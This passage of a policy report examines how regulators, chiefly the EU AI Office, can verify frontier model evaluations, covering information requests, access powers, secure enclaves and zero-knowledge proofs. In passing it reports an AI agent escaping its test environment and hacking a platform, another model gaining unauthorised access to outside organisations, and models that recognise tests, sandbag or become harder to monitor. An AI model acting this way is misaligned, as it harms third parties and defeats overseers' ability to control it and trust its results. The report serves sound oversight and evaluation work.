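Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request. Article 91 applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code, and it is the AI Office's main way to get the details that signatories must put in a Model Report from non-signatories such as Meta.

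The first requests went out on 24 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers. The AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on other firms' models. Either could alert officials to omissions in a provider's answers.

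The case of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the AI Office is willing to demand more than providers volunteer. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. Some legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

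*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for evaluations because testers rely on models' written reasoning to notice when the models cheat or are aware of being tested.

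Information requests can reveal much about how a provider tested its model, but the provider still writes the answers. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

### When the AI Office can test a model

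The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, for either of two purposes. The Office can assess whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel issues a formal alert.

The choice of purpose affects how quickly the AI Office can act. Whether a provider's tests reflected the state of the art is a question of compliance, so officials must first request information and be able to explain why the answers were not enough. An investigation of systemic risk has no such precondition, so if a new model appeared to be helping people make weapons, the AI Office could act without waiting for the provider's answers.

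Before requesting access, the AI Office can choose to open a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. This could save officials weeks. They could learn which scaffold worked best, which results surprised the provider's staff and which versions of the model exist, and so know what to request.

### What the access can include

The Act mentions only access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is much more detailed.

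Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission's decision must specify the means, components and conditions of access, and a deadline. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It may include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and it may let evaluators inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. It can match or exceed the access that the provider's own employees have.

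This goes at least as far as AL3, the white-box level that Charnock and colleagues place beyond the state of the art. The AI Office may therefore have the legal right to use methods that few people outside the companies that develop AI have practised.

The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum levels for speed and throughput. Such constraints can determine whether a test is possible at all. Giving a model 50 million tokens for each of the 71 hacking puzzles that McFadyen and colleagues used would take 3.55 billion tokens. One attempt at every puzzle would take 41 days through an interface limited to 1,000 tokens a second.

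Access to the weights is especially useful for checking a claim that a model cannot do something. Officials could train the model further, raise its token budget and look for hidden abilities. If it then completed tasks that it had failed in the provider's tests, they would have evidence that it has the ability and that the provider's elicitation was weak. Another failure would leave them unsure, as it would any other tester, whether the model lacks the ability or their own elicitation was too weak.

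*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as a reason for this kind of access. METR wrote that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but METR's own statement supports the point.

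Uuk also asked the Commission to state explicitly that its powers cover versions of a model without safeguards. Article 2 of the final regulation does not mention such versions. If the provider's staff can use one, the clause on employees' access should cover it. If none exists, the AI Office could ask for the weights and train the model not to refuse, although it is less clear that it could make the provider do this training.

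Article 2 sets a deadline for providing access but no minimum or maximum length for the evaluation, so a provider cannot insist that the Commission finish in a week. But officials under pressure to reach a decision could still cut a test short, as many private evaluators have had to. The 20 business days that the Code gives as an example for providers would be a reasonable starting point for the AI Office too.

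### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the AI Office's questions might train its next model on them or adjust the current model in response to the test. When Anthropic insisted on keeping the ARC Prize Foundation's prompts, the foundation could only decline to test Claude Fable 5, but the AI Office does not have to accept such terms.

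The regulator would still have to confirm that the provider had switched off the logs. If it tested the model through an ordinary programming interface, it would have to take the provider's word for this. It could check more thoroughly with access to the hosting infrastructure. It could also avoid the problem by running the model on computers it controls, but it would then have to protect the weights against theft.

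Without logs, a provider would also find it harder to notice a security breach or to contest a finding. If the AI Office reported that a model had given working instructions for a weapon, and held the only record of the exchange, the provider could not check whether officials had misread the output or used the wrong settings. The AI Office therefore needs to keep complete records of its own. Disabling logs also does not stop the model itself from recognising a test.

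### Experts who test on the Commission's behalf

Articles 3 and 4 of the regulation let the Commission appoint independent experts to help with this work, who may come from an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which would probably be the fastest route in an emergency.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with AI companies. It must also consider any contracts with the provider under investigation or other providers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has worked on earlier evaluations for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they see confidential. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly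 and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

These rules are looser than those for some other EU experts. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years. The AI regulation tells the Commission to take past contracts into account, but these do not automatically exclude anyone. Uuk also recommended a waiting period before an expert can take a job with a provider. Articles 3 and 4 do not set one, so an expert hoping for such a job may be reluctant to criticise the company.

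A stricter rule would leave fewer people to choose from, because much of the expertise in testing frontier models is inside the companies that build them or in organisations those companies pay. Uuk accepts this and proposes letting people move straight from providers into evaluation work until August 2028, with tighter limits afterwards. This seems a sensible compromise as long as nobody evaluates a former employer's model.

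Unlike in a private evaluation, the provider does not choose the expert or control the expert's access. An expert who reaches an unwelcome conclusion can still lose future work from the industry, but the provider cannot end the evaluation.

### What an evaluation can lead to

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that recall was possible "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

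The AI Office can also discuss commitments with the provider under Article 93, and the Commission can then make them binding. If a provider's tests are weak, a commitment to repeat them with larger token budgets might be more useful than a fine, which can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

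The AI Office lacks the resources to use these powers fully. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

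The Code's drafting chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is not neutral, since it signed the open letter calling for fuller enforcement, but a simple calculation supports its concern.

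If ten providers have models with systemic risk, 38 people are fewer than four per provider. Those people need to cover biology, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and a specialist in one can help little with another. They also have to read Model Reports as new models keep coming out. By comparison, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took a team of four more than a year and answered one question about one risk.

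Computing is also expensive. The reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 assumed a price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, one attempt at each of the 71 hacking puzzles with the 50-million-token budget would cost about $177,500, and five attempts at each would cost nearly $900,000. Articles 2 to 4 of the regulation do not specify who pays. The Commission could reduce the cost by making free use of the provider's computers a condition of access, though providers might contest this.

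Outside help can fill some of the gaps. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, as Mätzler notes, and it can call on the scientific panel. Officials would still need enough expertise to choose the right experts, define the task and judge the result.

Delayed access also limits what regulators can test. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had to wait for a model from a company that has signed the Code. An evaluation that begins months late may describe a model that customers have already replaced.

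The AI Office therefore has to be selective. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that it should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Touzet said it could perhaps start with cyber risks, but should not ignore biology or loss of control just because no incident has occurred. The office could check every Model Report for completeness, ask for more samples in a handful of cases, and reserve full evaluations for one or two models a year. If providers could not predict which models it would choose, even a few evaluations would give all of them a reason to test carefully.

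### Hungary's proposal for earlier involvement

The AI Office usually sees the full evidence only when a model is about to go on sale or is already on sale. In October 2026 Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could take part while a company is still developing and testing a model. The experts could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*.

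Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, compared the idea with Dario Amodei's call to involve outside experts in development and testing, but argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. A permanent team would have much the same advantages as evaluators embedded in a company, such as seeing failed runs that a provider may not keep.

The plan faces several obstacles. Most of the leading developers are American and train their models outside the EU, and the US government has already asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. The power to stop development would also go well beyond Article 93, which mainly covers models on the market. And the plan would compete for specialists that the AI Office is struggling to recruit. A smaller version, in which EU experts observe the final round of tests before release, would be easier to staff and still let them see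 how the provider produced its scores.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies much more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

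*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves it to companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and to government bodies to verify their claims. The results should help lawmakers write better rules later.

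So far the law does more to build trust than to enable verification. It gives California no equivalent of Article 92, so officials cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing. They can check a company's later reports against its published framework, and whistleblowers or incidents may reveal that a statement was false. But a truthful summary of a weak test would be hard to challenge. Ziosi acknowledges part of this problem and recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

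SB 53 has one advantage over the EU's system in that its summaries are public, so researchers and rival companies can criticise them. The EU's fuller Model Reports go only to the AI Office. The Code also requires public summaries, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Specialist staff could make better use of what companies disclose, but even they cannot confirm a score from summaries alone.

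### Testing by the US federal government

The federal government has the technical means to test models itself through CAISI, but its legal position is weaker. Euronews' *Az EU-val ellentétben Trump új MI-paktuma a technológiai cégekre bízza az ellenőrzést* (2026) reports that a pact President Trump announced in September leaves the checking to technology companies, unlike the EU's approach. CAISI had no director in November, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026).

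Critics also object that the criteria in the federal testing framework are secret. If nobody outside the government knows what score counts as a pass, how many attempts the model gets or which risks the tests cover, the public learns very little from hearing that the government tested a model. Developers cannot prepare properly, and the EU cannot tell whether an American result meets its own standard. The government could publish the categories, scoring rules and thresholds without revealing any test questions.

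Congress may eventually strengthen federal oversight. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### The UK and Australia

AISI's work shows that a government can learn a lot without legal powers if companies cooperate. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of a model in September 2025. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, and the company tried to reproduce the findings on both the snapshots and the final version. This is a good way to address the fact that a model may change between testing and release.

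Anthropic also says that it does not store the content of external evaluations. That gives AISI much the same protection as the EU's power over logging, but Anthropic could withdraw it. The UK and the EU would both gain from cooperating, because the UK has experienced testers but cannot insist on access, while the EU can insist on access but has fewer people to use it. The Act's secrecy rules would limit what confidential material the AI Office could share.

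Australia is considering mandatory independent evaluations, under which developers could no longer choose whether anyone outside the company tests their models. How much the government could verify would depend largely on whom the evaluators work for. If the developer selects them and receives the only full report, the government would get little more than California does. If they report directly to the government and can describe any access they were refused, officials could check a developer's claims without a large testing staff of their own.

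## Checking a result without revealing the test or the model

An outside evaluator has two obvious ways to run a secret test on a closed model, but each exposes either the test or the model. The evaluator can send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them and train later models on them. Or the developer can give the evaluator the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and dangerous if misused. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

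Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with four sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when the sets overlap in both directions:

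P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need information the developer wants to keep secret, such as the weights, a version without safeguards and even the exact version number, since a developer who conceals it can swap models between the test and the release. The developer, in turn, needs the evaluator's confidential questions if it is to run them. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements rarely protect the evaluator's confidential information. Most evaluators rely on the developer's promise not to keep their prompts, and even the European Commission, which can order a provider to switch off its logs, needs a way to confirm that the provider has done so. Cryptography and specialised chips can replace part of this trust.

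### Committing to a model and a test in advance

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its fingerprint or find a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a model's weights without revealing them, and an evaluator can do the same for the questions, answer key and scoring code. The evaluator should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who guessed a short question could confirm the guess by hashing it.

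If either side later shows the file to a checker, the checker can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file hasn't changed since the commitment. This prevents an evaluator from dropping questions unnoticed after seeing the results. A developer could also commit to a danger threshold before the test, which would show that it didn't choose the threshold after seeing the score.

If the developer commits to its model before seeing the test questions, it cannot train that model on them. But it can train its next model on them, so this works only if the evaluator can produce a new test for each model.

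A commitment requires little trust beyond confidence in the hash function, but it does not show what the model scored or that the fingerprint belongs to the model on sale.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to evaluations, using a type of proof that is short and quick to check. The statement to prove is that a model with a published fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions. The method works as follows:

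1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that any correct run must satisfy. Software uses this list to produce a large proving key and a small verification key.
2. The developer runs the model on the test in the normal way and records the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, the developer combines the proving key with the secret weights to generate a proof that the committed model produced it.
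4. The developer publishes all the proofs together, or combines them into one that reveals only the final score.
5. Anyone with the verification key can check the result without seeing the weights.

The checker has to trust the mathematics, the software and a set of shared parameters. Whoever creates these parameters must destroy certain secret numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The method also reveals the model's general design, such as whether it is a transformer.

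The proof protects the model's weights, but the greater difficulty for a regulator with a secret test is that the developer still runs the model and therefore sees the questions. South and colleagues describe a variant that hides the questions from the public, but not from the developer.

It is also very slow. The largest language model in their experiments had 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Proving one run took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte key, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate run for every token it writes, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about 77 hours to prove, though the developer could shorten this by working on several proofs in parallel. Proving time grows roughly in line with the number of operations, and a model with a trillion parameters is four million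 times larger than the one tested.

These figures date from 2024 and are not today's limit, because other researchers have built proof systems specifically for language models. But *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) still described the method of South and colleagues as orders of magnitude slower than its own hardware-based alternative.

### Running the test inside a secure enclave

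A secure enclave is a protected environment on a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign an "attestation", a list of fingerprints of the software the enclave has loaded. Before sending anything, each party supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new. Each party then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.

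Schnabl and colleagues turned this into a three-step protocol:

1. If the model is too large, the enclave makes a compressed version and signs a statement that links its fingerprint to the original's.
2. The developer and the evaluator each send encrypted files to a fresh enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. The statement goes into a public log.
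3. When the developer later offers the model to users from an enclave, each answer can come with a signed statement that the same model produced it.

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this method hides both the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, but both sides have to trust the chip manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection holds unless the manufacturer and the company operating the computer collude, or the software inside has a flaw.

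Each side may want to keep some of its code secret, which makes the software harder to trust. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out sensitive passages if the enclave can confirm that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This restriction would complicate tests in which the model browses the web.

An attestation also covers only what the enclave measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a system that runs AI models in enclaves for WhatsApp users. The auditors found 28 fixable issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run other code while the attestation still looked correct to an evaluator who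 checked only the signature. The enclave protects the weights only while the model is running there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* excludes other risks, such as insecure backups, from its scope.

### What enclaves cost and how large a model they can hold

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. It ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 1.84 tokens per second, about a hundredth of the speed of an ordinary GPU. At that rate, a single hacking puzzle would take more than ten months if it used the full 50-million-token budget from McFadyen and colleagues.

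GPUs with built-in encryption have since removed most of this penalty. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports measurements of several models of up to 397 billion parameters on newer chips.

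| Measurement | Model | Hardware | Cost of using an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Ordinary processor | 2.2 times the price per token of a similar processor without an enclave, and 48 times that of a GPU |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight H200 GPUs | About 7% more time, or 33–38% with tools that read internal activity |
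| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four or eight B200 GPUs | About 1.5% less output on four GPUs and 3% on eight |

The slowdown comes mainly from communication, since the GPU calculates at full speed. A processor normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with one command. Tools that copy out a model's internal activity prevent this, so each instruction has to cross an encrypted link separately. Asad and Grunseid measured about 16 microseconds per instruction with encryption and 3.5 without. They also found that poorly configured software can add 30–40% overhead even in ordinary use, and that training a model in an enclave takes 10–13% longer. White-box access and further training therefore add more overhead than only asking the model questions, though still far less than a zero-knowledge proof.

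Pour Demain ran its tests on a commercial platform from Tinfoil, and Tinfoil's staff published the figures. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured speed but not security. Still, the GPU measurements suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle for models that fit on one machine. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had written that confidential evaluations would have to become significantly more efficient before they were viable for frontier models.

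Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need groups of machines that exchange encrypted data. They have yet to do this and present it as the next step. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this setup. GLM-5.1 shows that an enclave can hold a very large model, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the method on any of the strongest closed models of late 2026.

### The trials so far

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the first practical trial between a developer and a government evaluator, held in 2024, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with the UK's AISI and Anthropic. The participants used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret test. Each side first published a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test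 code without seeing the real material. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on the computation took most of the rest. OpenMined notes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial used only public material, so it did not have to protect a real secret.

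On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google DeepMind model, without showing Google their prompts or seeing the model's weights. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, used prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in the local context.

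AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then reported to Google in confidence, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The trial shows that two organisations can protect real secrets in this way, but the partners published no score for the model, so the public has no result to verify. The prompts tested whether the model would produce harmful content, which is closer to a propensity evaluation than to a test of what it can do.

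The evaluators had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose that removing the company's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google also ran the cloud. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud operator, which here was the company whose model was being tested. Nothing indicates that Google saw the prompts, but cryptography alone could not assure AVERI that it hadn't.

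A neutral cloud company and published reference software would remove much of this dependence. The parties could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, so that a checker could choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the weights or the questions.

The remaining obstacle is mostly administrative. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Standard contracts and pre-approved software could make both faster. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

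### How a regulator could verify a score

Suppose a provider claims that its new model scores below 50% on questions about planning dangerous biology experiments. The provider would add stronger safeguards if the model reached 50%. The AI Office has 400 unpublished questions of this kind and wants to check the claim without revealing them.

1. The two sides agree on the scaffold, the token budget and the scoring rule, with one attempt per question. They choose a cloud company that neither controls.
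2. The provider publishes the fingerprint of the model's weights. The AI Office publishes a fingerprint for each question and its answer, and one for the scoring code.
3. Both sides check the enclave's attestation and then send their encrypted files.
4. The enclave recomputes all the fingerprints and stops if any of them differ from the published ones. Otherwise it runs the test.
5. The AI Office receives the encrypted transcripts. Both sides receive the score, which is 168 out of 400, and a signed statement that links it to the fingerprints.

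The score is 42%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so the result supports the provider's claim. A rival can also check the signature. It learns that a model with a particular fingerprint answered 168 of the committed questions correctly, but it learns nothing about the questions or the weights.

The AI Office needs the transcripts to check for problems that the score alone would not show. The provider cannot see them, so it cannot easily contest a mistake. Giving each question a separate fingerprint helps. If the two sides disagree about question 212, the AI Office can show it to an independent expert, who can use its fingerprint to confirm that it is the question from the test, while the other 399 stay secret.

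### Whether the test is valid

The signed statement establishes that the score is correct under the agreed conditions, but not that the 400 questions measure the ability to cause harm. An enclave can correctly run a badly designed test, and South and colleagues accept that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

Secrecy makes this problem worse because fewer people can look for faults. If the evaluator published its questions after the test, as Chandra and colleagues did, specialists could look for errors that might change the result. The earlier fingerprints would prove that these were the questions it had used.

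An enclave also cannot undo an earlier leak of the questions, and the signature on a contaminated score will still be valid.

### Whether the testers tried hard enough

The attestation can cover the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget, so neither side can misreport them later. This improves on system cards that describe elicitation in a sentence. But the attestation records only how the testers ran the model, not whether the budget was large enough.

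A developer could also run the test many times in different enclaves and present the lowest score. The public log in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol prevents this only if every run must appear in the log, and even then the log would not include practice runs outside an enclave. An enclave also does not make a model less likely to recognise a test and underperform.

Enclaves can even make good elicitation harder. They disable debugging features because these could expose the protected data, so engineers may struggle to find out why a tool failed halfway through a test. Testers can fix many such faults beforehand on a fake version of the model, but some will appear only on the real one.

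### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

If the provider serves its customers from enclaves, each answer can carry proof that it came from the tested weights. South and colleagues propose a check that needs fewer proofs, in which a customer or auditor picks an answer the provider has already given and challenges the provider to prove which model produced it. If the provider had secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution.

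Both checks depend on a fingerprint that changes completely when the developer alters a single number in the weights. Developers update their models often, and an outsider cannot tell from a changed fingerprint whether the update is a harmless repair or a far more capable model. Brundage and colleagues mention techniques that might detect significant changes from a model's answers alone, but say that researchers do not yet understand the limits of these techniques well.

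The weights are also only part of what a customer uses. Anthropic's classifiers passed some of Claude Fable 5's prompts to an older model, which changed the answers without changing Fable 5's weights. A useful fingerprint would have to cover the filters, the system prompt and the rules for switching between models.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, an exact match between the tested model and the one on sale may not be desirable, because testers often need a helpful-only version, which differs by design. But testing a different version can also lead a regulator to underestimate a model. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

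Their first step suggests a way to handle both cases. An enclave could carry out the compression or further training itself and sign a statement describing how it made one model from the other. The regulator would then know how the tested and released models are related, but would still have to judge how much their differences affect the score.

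## Deciding whether a developer has met its evaluation duty

After reading a provider's records, questioning its evaluators and perhaps testing its model, the AI Office has to decide whether the provider has breached Article 55. A hypothetical case helps separate the questions in that decision.

Three providers, here called Alder, Birch and Cedar, have signed the Code of Practice and released leading models in October 2026. Each reports that its model gives novices little help in making a dangerous virus, and treats a score of 50% on its chosen test as the danger threshold.

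| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public benchmark of 200 multiple-choice virology questions | Secret in-house test of 120 questions about failed experiments | Outside evaluator's test of 100 questions about planning experiments |
| Model tested | Standard version | Version trained not to refuse, then trained further on 2,000 examples by virologists | Standard version |
| Conditions | One attempt, no tools | Ten attempts, with tools | Ten business days, inputs and outputs only |
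| Reported score | 44% | 35% | 30% |

The tests differ, so Cedar's 30% does not mean that its model knows less than Alder's.

### Whether the provider ran the test it reported

Alder's claim is the easiest to check. The AI Office re-runs the benchmark through Alder's public interface and gets 46%. Chance could easily explain the difference between this score and the one Alder claimed.

Only Birch has its test questions, so the AI Office asks for a numbered list of every item and run, then picks which transcripts to read. The list includes a run that Birch's Model Report left out. Birch explains that a software fault stopped the run after 30 questions, and the logs support this. Birch would have found it much harder to explain leaving out a complete run with a higher score.

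For Cedar, officials go directly to the evaluator. Its transcripts show that it tested a version from three weeks before release. The evaluator repeats the test on the released model and gets 31%, so the later changes made little difference.

### Whether the test was sound

Alder's records show that its model answered 88 questions correctly, got 62 wrong and refused the other 50. Alder counted the refusals as wrong answers. Excluding them raises the score from 44% to 59% (88 out of 150), which is above the threshold. Even the reported 44% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the upper end of its range just reaches 50%. Alder reported its score accurately, but the score does not support its conclusion.

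Checking Birch's answer key takes expertise, so an independent virologist reviews 40 of the 120 questions and finds two where the key marks a correct answer as wrong. With two errors in 40, the whole test could contain as many as 17, and correcting that many would raise Birch's score to 49%. The AI Office therefore asks the virologist to check the other 80 questions too. The virologist finds six errors in all, and correcting them raises the score to 40%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The result still supports Birch's claim, but less strongly than before.

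Cedar's evaluator wrote clear questions, had other experts review them and reported its margin of error. The AI Office finds nothing wrong with the test itself.

### Whether elicitation was adequate

Alder gave its model one attempt and no tools, and tested only a version that refuses dangerous questions. This falls well short of the Code's requirement to minimise under-elicitation.

Birch can show how its score changed as it tried harder. The version trained not to refuse scored 22%, and further training on the virologists' examples raised this to 35%. More attempts and larger token budgets added almost nothing. A technique nobody has tried could still raise the score, but Birch has good evidence that it used its own methods fully.

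Cedar relied on its evaluator, which had too little access to do the same. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what a government evaluator wants from a developer, including the ability to turn safeguards off, access to train the model further, and regular discussions with the staff who know the model best. Cedar's evaluator asked for the first two, and Cedar refused on security grounds. The evaluator did competent work, but its access was so limited that Cedar cannot use a low score as strong evidence that its model lacks the ability.

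### Whether a clearly better method was available

The AI Office now needs to know whether better elicitation would have changed the results. For Alder, correcting how refusals were treated is enough to show that it would have.

Cedar's answers to information requests do not settle the matter, so the AI Office uses its power to test the model. The office removes the model's refusals and trains it further with published techniques, and the score rises from 30% to 38%. Officials then try the method Birch described in its confidential report. The score rises to 61%, which is above the threshold even allowing for the margin of error.

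A higher score does not prove that a method is better. Cedar could argue that the 2,000 examples taught its model new skills instead of revealing skills it already had. The AI Office can test this by giving the same training to an older, much weaker model. If that model gains only 4 points, the examples alone probably do not explain Cedar's much larger gain. But a stronger model may learn faster from the same examples, so this result would not rule out Cedar's argument.

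The AI Office should also check that a method works on more than one model before treating it as the state of the art, because a technique that suits Cedar's model may not work on Alder's.

### Whether the provider should have known

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. Any fine therefore depends largely on whether the provider should have known of a better evaluation method.

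Alder has little excuse. The Code mentions further training, tools and scaffolds, and for years developers have tested model versions that don't refuse requests. The industry has also published some of its methods. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member companies. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's guide to testing, refers readers to published protocols for testing AI agents, including one from METR and one from NIST. A company with the budget to train a leading model can pay staff to keep up with these publications.

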